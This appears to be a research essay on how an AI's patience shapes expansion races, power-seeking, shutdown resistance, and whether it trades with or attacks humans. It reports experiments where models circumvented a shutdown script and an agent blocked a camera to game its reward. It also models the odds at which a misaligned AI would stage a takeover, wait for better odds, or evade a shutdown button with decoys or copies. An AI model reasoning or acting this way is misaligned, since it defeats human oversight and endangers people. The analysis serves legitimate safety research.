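A paperclip maximiser has no use for what other civilisations would build, so *a* is close to zero and it gains nearly the full value by getting there first. An AI that wanted the universe to contain happy minds would gain only 36% if it expected aliens to create as many as it would.

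### Do rivals make haste worthwhile?

With no rivals, a century's delay costs about two parts in 100 million of the reachable universe. Rivals increase the cost because they keep advancing while the AI waits. Suppose the AI and its neighbours expand at the same speed and would meet T years after the AI set out. If it leaves *t* years late, each border moves towards it by half the distance that its probes would have covered in that time. The share of its territory that it loses is then about

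3t / 2T

This ignores the expansion of the universe and assumes every neighbour is as close as the nearest one, so it probably overstates the loss. The table applies it to one of Hanson and colleagues' scenarios, with *n* = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light. In that scenario, the chance of a meeting is 1% within 19 million years, 25% within 488 million, and 75% within 2.2 billion.

| Delay | First meeting in 19 million years | In 488 million years | In 2.2 billion years |
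|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0008% | 0.00003% | 0.000007% |
| 1,000 years | 0.008% | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 1 million years | 8% | 0.3% | 0.07% |

A patient AI would wait several centuries if that made it even slightly more likely to succeed, because it would lose so little by waiting. It would lose much only if it waited around a million years and other civilisations were unusually close.

Waiting can even help it win the race. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) shows that a later and faster probe overtakes an earlier one if the delay is less than

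L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

where L is the distance and v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds. Over 370 million light years, raising the speed from 50% to 51% of the speed of light saves about 14.5 million years. An AI that expected to improve its engines at all would do better to finish the work than to launch at once.

Timing can matter more against rivals at home, because they start from the same place and the distances are short. Sandberg describes two groups racing to a destination 200 light years away. One has most of the Solar System's resources and gets there in 240 years. The other would need 361 years, but can arrive in 214 by first settling nearby stars and using their energy for a final dash. This plan fails if the group gathers resources for less than 7 years or more than 40. If both groups play well, the richer one wins, which gives the poorer one a reason to launch early and in secret. An AI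 with competitors in the Solar System could therefore care a great deal about losing a decade, even if it was indifferent to what aliens might do in the next thousand years.

Competition might make AIs hurry even if no single AI had a reason to. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonists who land at a star, build up resources and send "seeds" to further stars. He assumes that colonies differ in their values, act independently and can't enforce ownership of stars they haven't reached. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier will be descended from those who moved fastest, since everyone else will have fallen behind.

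This selection uses up whatever the frontier colonies produce. Suppose an average of two seeds launched from each star survived. Some colonists could then launch a little sooner or aim a little further, and they would pull ahead and still increase in number despite heavier losses. Others would copy or outdo them until an average of only one seed per star survived. All the growth at each star would then go into replacing seeds lost on the way to the next.

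Even these colonists don't always leave as soon as they can. While a colony is growing quickly, waiting lets it send many more seeds, so Hanson finds that it should launch only once its growth starts to slow. He suggests the same could apply to the first departure from our Solar System. Although the winning colonists would be in a great hurry about other things, they would also wait any length of time for an investment whose returns kept up with the moving frontier.

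Sandberg doubts that expansion would waste so much. Probes that jump directly between galaxies would go through only a few generations, so selection would have little time to act. Physics also limits useful speed, and reaching that limit takes very little energy compared with what the expansion gains. But he agrees that groups racing at the speed limit might launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of a large payoff, and that nobody could easily coordinate them once they were far apart.

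In Hanson's later account (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. An AI that could make all its probes keep the same goal would largely escape selection within its own territory, because none of them would try to outrun the others. It would still lose ground to any neighbouring civilisation that expanded faster.

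## Does a longer horizon make an AI seek power and resist shutdown?

An AI that wants to settle distant galaxies and an AI that wants to prove theorems could both use electricity, money and computers, and neither could keep working after humans switched it off. Bostrom, building on Omohundro, generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis: a few intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis doesn't specify how far ahead these agents plan. But an agent usually has to give something up now to get resources that help it later, so its planning horizon affects whether it wants them.

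In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that divides its resources among the regions of a small universe. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it ties up some resources for a while but eventually returns more than it used, as building solar panels does. They show that the agent loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch in a region it doesn't care about, and gains if the extra resources help it elsewhere. The agent is perfectly patient because it judges a history only by its final state, so it doesn't count any delay in returning the resources against a plan.

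A less patient agent might not build the panels. Suppose a panel takes 100 units of energy to build and returns 8 units a year for 30 years. An agent that discounts at 1% a year values the return at about 206 units and builds the panel, while one that discounts at 10% values it at 69 units and doesn't. A horizon of a few decades is therefore enough to give an AI a reason to gather resources.

### Turner's results on power

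Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are best for most possible goals. Their agent moves step by step between states, each of which gives it a reward, and it discounts later rewards exponentially, with the discount factor δ applied to each step instead of each year. One of their examples has a starting point with three exits:

- Left leads through an entrance to a room with one spot where the agent can stay and another that it can only visit and leave again.
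- Right leads through an entrance to a room with two spots, and the agent can stay in either.
- Off leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave.

Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. If δ is near 0, the agent compares only the possible next states, and the two entrances and the shutdown state are equally likely to offer the highest reward. If δ is near 1, the agent cares almost entirely about where it will spend the rest of its time, so it is more likely to choose the larger room.

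| Discount factor | Left is best | Right is best | Off is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Near 1 | 29% | 47% | 24% |

In this model, the shutdown state has a random reward like every other state, so some agents would like it best. Most avoid it because it offers only one way to spend the future, while the rest of the environment offers several. If the agent could choose among 999 other places to stay, shutdown would be best for only one goal in a thousand. Turner and colleagues make the same point about the video game Pac-Man. A player about to walk into a ghost can reach thousands of other situations by turning away, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

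The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a δ of 1. Some other results hold at every discount factor. For example, if one option offers a copy of everything another offers, it is best for at least as many goals. But this requires a symmetry that real environments seldom have. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended the theory to many agents that don't choose perfectly, and found that the tendency to seek power strengthens as the power at stake grows.

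δ applies to each step, so an agent can have a δ near 1 without a cosmic horizon. If a step is one day, an agent that discounts at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.9997. When everything it might want is a few days away, it will behave much like an agent with no time preference.

### Thornley's three theorems

Turner counts goals, while Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, examines what a single agent's preferences imply. The aim is an agent that shuts down when humans press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's theorems suggest that these three properties are hard to achieve together.

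The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Suppose the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. It will then reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the future in which it stays on, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the future in which it is off.

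An agent could avoid both by having no preference about shutdown, but the second theorem implies that this would rarely happen. For example, an agent that wants to discover facts might discover anywhere from 0 to 5 in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer within lives of the same length, and can rank any two lives or call them exactly equal, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of those pairs, so it has a reason to interfere with the button in at least 30.

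Tampering takes time and effort that the agent could spend on its goal, which might deter it. But the third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence a later press of the shutdown button. In Thornley's example, the agent can discover 50 facts today before humans shut it down, or spend today stopping the shutdown and discover 101 facts tomorrow. Even an agent that gives tomorrow's facts half the weight of today's would stop the shutdown, because half of 101 is 50.5.

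The amounts become much larger when the agent has a long future to lose. Suppose humans will switch an AI off permanently at the end of this year unless it interferes. If it stays on, it will produce the same amount every year for a million years. The table shows the most it would give up to be sure of staying on, and the smallest reduction in the chance of shutdown for which it would sacrifice one year's output.

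| Annual discount rate | Most it would give up | Reduction worth a year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Counts this year only | nothing | none |
| 50% | 1 year's output | 100 percentage points |
| 10% | 9 years' output | 11 percentage points |
| 1% | 99 years' output | 1 percentage point |
| One part in a million | 632,000 years' output | 1 in 632,000 |
| None | 1 million years' output | 1 in a million |

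Thornley asks whether humans could make tampering not worthwhile for the agent. That might work against an agent near the top of the table, but one near the bottom would use everything it had to improve its chances very slightly. It would also have reason to look for methods its developers hadn't thought of, such as building a decoy button or a copy of itself that ignores the real button. This is why Thornley doubts that training an AI to dislike tampering would be enough. The dislike might cover only the methods that came up in training, or be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain.

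The table assumes that shutdown ends everything the AI values. A paperclip maximiser that expected a successor to make 90% as many paperclips would lose only a tenth as much from being shut down, and the amounts in the middle column would fall by a factor of ten. So an AI with a cosmic goal might not resist shutdown if others would continue its work, but it would strongly resist retraining that changed its goal, even if the machine kept running.

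Patience can also make an AI slower to act, because it loses little by waiting. But developers replace their models often. If an AI has a 10% chance each year of being replaced by one with different goals, it has only a 59% chance of lasting five years. Waiting that long would make sense only if an AI that survived the wait were at least 1.7 times as likely to succeed as it is now. The risk of replacement may therefore push a very patient AI to act soon, just as it would an impatient one, and the patient AI has far more to lose if it is replaced.

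### How much does convergence predict?

Several philosophers think that arguments of this kind prove less than they seem to. Dmitri Gallow agrees that some intermediate goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Gallow also finds that agents tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. So a preference for options isn't automatically a preference for domination. This is less reassuring if an AI has a use for billions of galaxies, because it might consider the options that humans provide a small loss.

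In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the convergence thesis needs an account of what it means for an act to promote a goal, and that the leading accounts don't support its alarming conclusions. If that is right, the usual short argument has a gap, although an AI with a specific goal and a clear path to power could still be dangerous.

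Thorstad objects to Turner's results because he thinks counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Dreamland offers more places to stay than both rooms together, so by Turner's reasoning most agents should go there. If they would, humans have an easy way to contain them. If they wouldn't, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then we can't predict much about an agent's behaviour from the number of states. This seems a strong objection to treating the percentages in Turner's example as forecasts. It doesn't affect Thornley's theorems, which start from the agent's preferences.

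Thorstad also points out that an AI could want power without being willing to disempower humanity to get it. Most people have a use for money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An AI trained on human writing may also care about other things. Thorstad allows an exception he calls "rapid swamping", in which an agent values one of its goals so much that achieving it outweighs the harm of disempowering humans. A long horizon makes swamping more likely if the goal takes vast resources. Suppose an AI would refuse to harm humans for anything less than a million stars. That threshold would protect humans if the AI only wanted to control the Solar System, but the Virgo Supercluster alone exceeds it by a factor of ten million. The AI would be more likely to keep refusing if its refusal were an absolute rule, or if it also cared about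 what humans could become over the billions of years it was planning for.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. Suppose we know only that an agent has some goal and chooses whatever has the best expected result. If one option offers every prospect that another does, plus some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra prospects improve its chances of achieving its goal, whatever that goal is, as having more money roughly does, the agent will almost certainly choose them and will accept some risk to get them.

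Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases the thesis may predict nothing. Tarsney's proof uses a case that can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should choose the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of being satisfied instead of 92%. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. We therefore can't tell which option offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goal.

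Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. An AI that could seize the Solar System and launch probes from it would be in roughly this position. The thesis is therefore more informative about AIs that could make cosmic plans succeed than about AIs that have to live among powerful rivals.

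### Would an AI ignore a request to stop?

In Thornley's first theorem, the agent decides what to do about the shutdown button before anyone asks it to shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's preferences because it is evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, and because it gives an agent that cares about human wishes a further reason to obey. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if the agent is badly mistaken about human wishes or cares very little about them.

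This is a fair account of what the theorem leaves out, but it is little reassurance about a misaligned AI with a cosmic goal. A paperclip maximiser would take the request as evidence that humans object to its plans, which it probably knew already. Mainly, it would conclude that humans are now more likely to press the button and that it is more urgent to interfere.

Some experiments have tested whether models resist shutdown, though over very short horizons. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the script and answered further problems in 88–95% of trials. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok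 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over everything else. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down.

Thorstad reads these results mostly as a sign that the original instructions were unclear, which seems plausible. The results also suggest that an unfinished task may be enough to make an AI interfere with a shutdown, even if it doesn't care about next year.

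### Training for a shorter horizon

The third theorem suggests making AIs impatient as an obvious remedy. Developers could reward a model much more for results today than for results tomorrow, or only for the immediate effects of each action. A fully myopic agent would have no reason to give up anything today to avoid a shutdown tomorrow.

Thornley considers this promising but says an agent that won't accept a loss now for a larger gain later can't do much useful work. An AI that halves the value it places on things for each day they are delayed would refuse to spend 100 units of effort today on a repair that saves 150 tomorrow. Yet it would still resist shutdown in the example with 101 facts. A more patient AI would make the repair, but it would also give up more to stay on.

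Developers can partly avoid this drawback with the step-by-step approval that Carlsmith described, in which a supervisor supplies the foresight. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this method under the name MONA. In one test, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the session when it detected the box going in. An agent given ordinary training was rewarded for every box, and learned to block the camera so it could push in more. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the supervisor saw no value in it.

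The method gives up plans whose value the supervisor can't recognise, which may include many of the best ones. It doesn't rule out long-range goals that never affect behaviour in training. It also doesn't help when resisting shutdown has an immediate benefit, as it did for the models with maths problems to finish.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley has since proposed an agent that can plan far ahead but has no preference about how long it runs. It has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If its goal is to make paperclips, it prefers making 500 in ten years to making 400 in ten years, but has no preference between either of those and running for twenty years and making a million.

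This avoids the second theorem because the agent isn't indifferent in the ordinary sense. If it considered the ten-year and twenty-year lives exactly equal, adding one paperclip to either would make it prefer that life, but this agent still has no preference however many paperclips are added. Thornley argues that such an agent would behave like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die. It would make good use of whatever time it might have, including a million years, but wouldn't give up anything to get more.

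To train this behaviour, developers lower the agent's reward when it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. The best it can do is choose between lengths at random. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to change how long the game lasts. They measured neutrality by

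−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

where Pr(l) is the chance that the agent's game has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. They measured usefulness by the share of the available coins that the agent collected in a game of whatever length it ended up with. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

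Thorstad objects that an agent can fully meet this definition of usefulness and still do much worse than an ordinary agent. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet both get a perfect score for usefulness. If there were ten possible lengths and the longest game held most of the coins, the neutral agent would collect only about a tenth of the coins.

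How much the missing coins matter depends on who should decide when the agent stops. If humans should, an agent that makes no effort to prolong its own life is doing what its designers want, and the missing coins are what they give up for control. The loss is harder to accept for a machine that has to look after itself, such as a rover on Mars that must spend an hour driving to its charger. The experiments show that training can produce the pattern in simple coin-collecting agents, but not whether the pattern would last in an AI that understands its situation and has a strong reason to drop it.

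*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. It models shutdown as a game between a human and a machine in which every action includes an instruction to stay on or switch off. One of its requirements is that when the human wants the machine off, blocking the shutdown should always be a worse choice for the machine.

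### Restricting long-term planners by law

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, makes the simpler proposal that governments should bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. An agent that maximises its reward over a long period has an incentive to stop humans from ever withholding that reward. Testing may not reveal this incentive, because an agent that can plan to escape human control can also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

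The proposal's main advantage over the technical methods is that it doesn't require anyone to know how to train a safe horizon into an AI. But it would rule out some of the most valuable products, such as an AI that could run a company or a research programme for years. Step-by-step approval could make up for some of this loss.

Enforcement would be difficult because neither METR's task time horizon nor the length of a model's training episodes shows how far ahead the model's goals extend. Regulators would also have to decide what horizon is too long. A law that restricted only AIs with cosmic plans would not cover an AI that discounts at 10% a year, since it gives practically no weight to anything a few centuries away. Yet in the example above, that AI would give up nine years' output to avoid being switched off.

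## Would a patient AI trade with humans or take what they have?

An AI that expects humans to switch it off can fight them or offer them something in return for being left alone. Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that the choice depends on how the AI values cooperation compared with a successful attack and a failed one. Shulman found the drives Omohundro described less threatening in an AI that might beat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Such an AI has less reason to attack and is less likely to succeed if it does.

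### The odds at which an attack pays

Let *C* be the value to the AI of cooperating, *S* the value of a successful attack, *F* the value of a failed one, and *p* the chance of success. Attacking has the higher expected value when

pS + (1 − p)F > C

which rearranges to

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

Suppose a failed attack would leave an AI with nothing. If the AI has a resource-hungry goal and humans offer it a billionth of what it could win, it attacks whenever its chance of success is better than one in a billion. That offer is already generous, since a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies. If the AI instead has a resource-satiable goal and humans offer it 99% of what it wants, it attacks only if it is more than 99% sure of winning.

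Both results assume that cooperating is better for the AI than losing. If humans are going to delete it whatever it does, *C* equals *F* and the threshold falls to zero, so any chance of success is worth taking. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) concludes that threatening further penalties would do little good against a misaligned AI that already expects to be deleted.

Discounting reduces *S* when the prize is far away. For example, humans might offer the AI one star now, while a successful takeover would give it that star plus a galaxy of 100 billion others, which its probes would reach in 3 million years.

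| How the AI discounts | Chance of success above which it attacks |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 in 100 billion |
| One part in a million a year | 1 in 5 billion |
| One part in 100,000 a year | 99% |
| 1% a year | practically never |
| Hyperbolically, with k = 0.01 a year | 1 in 3.3 million |

Impatience protects humans only from plans with distant rewards. Suppose humans offer the AI half the Sun's output, and it could seize all of it equally quickly. Discounting then reduces the value of both options equally, so however impatient the AI is, it attacks if its chance of success is above 50%.

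### Waiting for better odds

Shulman compares attacking today with cooperating permanently, but an AI could also cooperate for now and attack later. The risk of being replaced limits how long it can reasonably wait, as it does for an AI resisting shutdown, and so does discounting the future.

In the table's example, the AI's chance of success starts at zero and rises each year by about a tenth of the remaining gap to 100%. The example excludes anything the AI gains from cooperating in the meantime.

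| | 0.1% yearly risk of replacement | 20% yearly risk of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Attacks after 46 years, with a 99% chance | Attacks after 4 years, with a 33% chance |
| 10% yearly discounting | Attacks after 7 years, with a 50% chance | Attacks after 3 years, with a 25% chance |

A patient AI that doesn't expect to be replaced soon could behave well for decades before launching an attack that almost certainly succeeds, so a long peaceful record would be weak evidence that it meant to stay peaceful. If the same AI expected its developers to replace it soon, it would attack early and probably fail.

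Rival AIs, like the threat of replacement, can push an AI to act early. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that if two AIs could each take over the world given enough preparation, each has to worry that the other will move first. An AI might then act on a slim chance of success because it expects its chances to get worse. Sotala imagines a series of such AIs, none of them very capable, doing catastrophic damage before humans contain them. Some might only be trying to reach a position where a stronger AI couldn't defeat them, rather than attempting a takeover.

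### Taxation and plunder

Even an AI that was certain to win might not take everything. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and the AI can buy or steal it. Thompson begins with humans in a strong position and weakens that position one step at a time.

At first, humans can punish an AI for theft by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI buys zinc instead of stealing it if it believes humans would carry out the punishment. They would do so only if punishing the AI harmed them less than tolerating the theft, so some small thefts would go unpunished.

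In the next version, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other territories. Humans can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory if the local AI steals too much. A sufficiently patient AI therefore takes only a moderate amount, leaving humans enough that they stay.

Thompson then removes the rivals, so that humans have nowhere to go. If the AI takes all their zinc, they lose their reason to produce more than they need, and there will be little to take in later years. The argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure ruler taxes its subjects instead of plundering them. Let *G* be what the AI gets in the year it plunders, *L* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it could collect in tax every year. If δ is the weight it gives next year relative to this one, it prefers to tax when

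δ(G − L) ≥ G − T

For example, suppose plunder yields 100 tonnes at once and 10 a year afterwards, while a tax yields 40 every year. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if δ is at least 60/90, or two-thirds, so the AI would prefer plunder only if it discounted by more than a third each year. It might even limit its own power, for instance by fixing a tax rate in advance, if that persuaded humans to produce more.

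The last version gives the AI only one chance to deal with humans, perhaps because many AIs want the same zinc and none has a secure claim to it. Humans respond by producing only enough for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it may pay in advance for a later delivery. It does this if

β ≥ I / E

where *E* is the value of the trade, *I* is the value of ignoring humans and doing something else, and β is the weight the AI gives to a benefit that arrives at delivery. If trade is worth 80 and ignoring humans is worth 60, β must be at least 0.75. A less patient AI ignores the humans, who are left poor but alive.

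Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that humans can neither punish nor escape. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. That doesn't follow, since an agent could live for a billion years and still care mostly about the current year. Thompson acknowledges that an AI with a long-term interest in human output might enslave people. He argues that it would at least provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output, so his model is more reassuring about human survival than about human freedom.

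### When human work is worth too little

Patience protects humans in Thompson's model because the AI gets less zinc once they stop producing. That might not be true if the AI could put their land and energy to better use. Suppose taxing humans yields 40 tonnes a year, while clearing them away and building its own mines yields nothing in the first year and 50 tonnes in every later year. The AI then gains more by clearing them away if its discount factor δ is above 0.8, meaning that it discounts by less than 20% a year. A less patient AI would keep taxing them.

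Thompson expects human output to remain valuable because of comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its computers, even if it could maintain them better itself.

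Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that this arithmetic depends on both parties continuing to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but it wasn't always worth feeding them, and many went to glue factories. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but they wouldn't necessarily have gained more from Native Americans' labour than from taking their land.

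If a worker needs 10 units of energy a day to live, and the AI could do the worker's job for 4, the AI would never pay more than 4 for the work, so the worker couldn't live on the wage. If the AI can take the worker's 10 units, it can do the job itself and have 6 left over. Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange would benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage or give the AI a reason to respect the worker's property.

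Salib and Goldstein accept this for an AI short of energy. They say it would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about an AI short of specialised computer chips, because people don't need those to survive. If doing a job itself would tie up chips that could produce something worth 50 units of energy, the AI gains by giving a human 20 units to do it. They add that a more capable AI might relieve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

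This seems a good reason to expect trade for a while, but not for a million years. An AI can turn energy and matter into more chips, so a chip shortage may last only until it has built enough factories. An AI that wants to collect all the Sun's light would then have a use for every watt. It would also have had time to design machines for whatever jobs humans still did more cheaply. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) similarly argues that reciprocity, or helping others in the expectation of help in return, lasts only while both sides have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example, because ravens have little to offer them.

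### The cost of sparing Earth

If humans have nothing to sell, an AI with no concern for them would be slightly better off taking Earth's sunlight than leaving it, even if it had the rest of the solar system. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky, so an AI building a Dyson sphere could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and lose only that fraction of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares asking for this gap to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send the money to someone he has no interest in helping.

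Keeping humans alive could take much less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts, or about 2 parts in 10^15 of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky uses this figure to argue that the size of the Solar System hardly matters. An AI that cared about humans could support them on a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, but the abundance of resources elsewhere wouldn't help them if it didn't care.

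The strongest reply accepts this reasoning but questions whether the AI would have no concern for humans at all. One commenter on the essay pointed to arguments by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, with which Shulman largely agreed, that a superintelligence might care a little about what happens to humans. People spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker beings, and an AI that learned from human behaviour might pick up some of that concern. If it were willing to spend a millionth of the Sun's output on human survival, that would be more than 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

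Another commenter noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, far more than $77. The question is then whether an AI would choose humans as one of its causes. Yudkowsky points out that someone giving away $77 at random would run out before reaching most possible recipients. But humans are hardly a random cause for an AI they built and trained on their own writing.

An AI that cared slightly about humans might still not save any of them. If it were dismantling Earth for materials, air and food would become scarce, and humans would need artificial habitats, which the AI might not care enough to build. It might care about something only loosely related to human welfare, such as a particular pattern of brain activity, and fill its computers with that. A stronger desire might also outweigh its concern, much as many people who dislike animal suffering still eat meat.

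The AI's patience also affects how much it would lose by working around humans. Suppose doing so would delay its expansion by a year. An AI that doesn't discount would lose about 2 parts in 10 billion of the reachable universe, so it would readily accept the delay if it cared enough about humans to give up one part in a million for them. An AI that discounts at 10% a year would lose a tenth of the value it expected, and the same level of concern would be far too weak to justify the delay. Humans are therefore better off with a patient AI, provided it cares about them at least slightly.

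Competition between AIs would take a very long time to eliminate one that spent a tiny share of its income on humans. An AI that earned 5% a year on its wealth, and gave up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that income, would take about 440 million years to fall 1% behind an otherwise identical rival. Competition endangers humans much earlier, while most industry is still on Earth and an AI that left Earth to humans would be at a serious disadvantage.

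A separate argument is that an AI could have selfish reasons to spare humans if it thought aliens or simulators might reward it for doing so.

### Contracts and property rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They want to make peace more profitable for both AIs and humans, and their case doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. Their argument concerns AIs that could threaten humanity but couldn't be sure of winning.

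They begin with the situation under current law, in which an AI is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer has a strong incentive to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The developer gets the benefit of the replacement, but anyone could suffer if the AI fights back. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these illustrative payoffs:

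| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't solve it, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

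A right not to be shut down might not solve the problem either. Humans who controlled an AI that didn't resist would have 5,000 and could let the AI keep 1,500 of it. Both sides would then do better than in a war, and humans would do better than if they left the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no such split would work, because the AI would need more than the 1,000 it would get in a war and humans would need more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything it gave the AI would come out of their own share.

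Trade increases the total that humans and AIs have between them. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a contract of that size. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Peace is then stable as long as each side expects it from the other. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so legal rights are partly meant to signal that humans intend to cooperate.

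The calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if an agent discounts by a fraction *d* from one trade to the next, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/*d* to it, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. An AI that trades every day will keep the peace if it discounts by up to about 20% a year, but one that trades once a year has to discount by less than 0.06% a year, so a patient AI would be a much better trading partner.

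Patience helps less if the prize or the odds can change. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter how long it trades first. A real AI might keep its earnings, use them to improve its chances and attack later for a prize that included other galaxies. Salib and Goldstein recognise that wealth could make AIs more dangerous, so they suggest making the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to increase their ability to harm humans. They also oppose giving AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities fully private. They argue that rights would still reduce the danger more often than they increased it, because an AI would have to be extremely powerful to win a war without losing much of what it was fighting for.

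Some evidence suggests that trade between humans promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict, and a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence may not apply to trade with an AI, because human trading partners have roughly similar abilities and can't make a million copies of themselves.

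The largest obstacle to a peaceful split may be that the balance of power keeps changing. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AIs and humans would find it especially hard to judge each other's strength and to make credible promises. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%. But if the AI's chance of winning will rise to 95% in ten years, it could then expect 76% from a war, and humans could hope to keep at most 24% in peace.

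Humans could therefore have at most 60% for ten years and 24% afterwards, compared with an expected 40% from fighting now. If they discount at 10% a year, the peaceful arrangement is worth about 47% to them, and they accept it. If they discount at 1%, it is worth only about 27%, so they are better off attacking while they still can. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. Human patience makes war more likely here because the agreement favours humans only in its early years.

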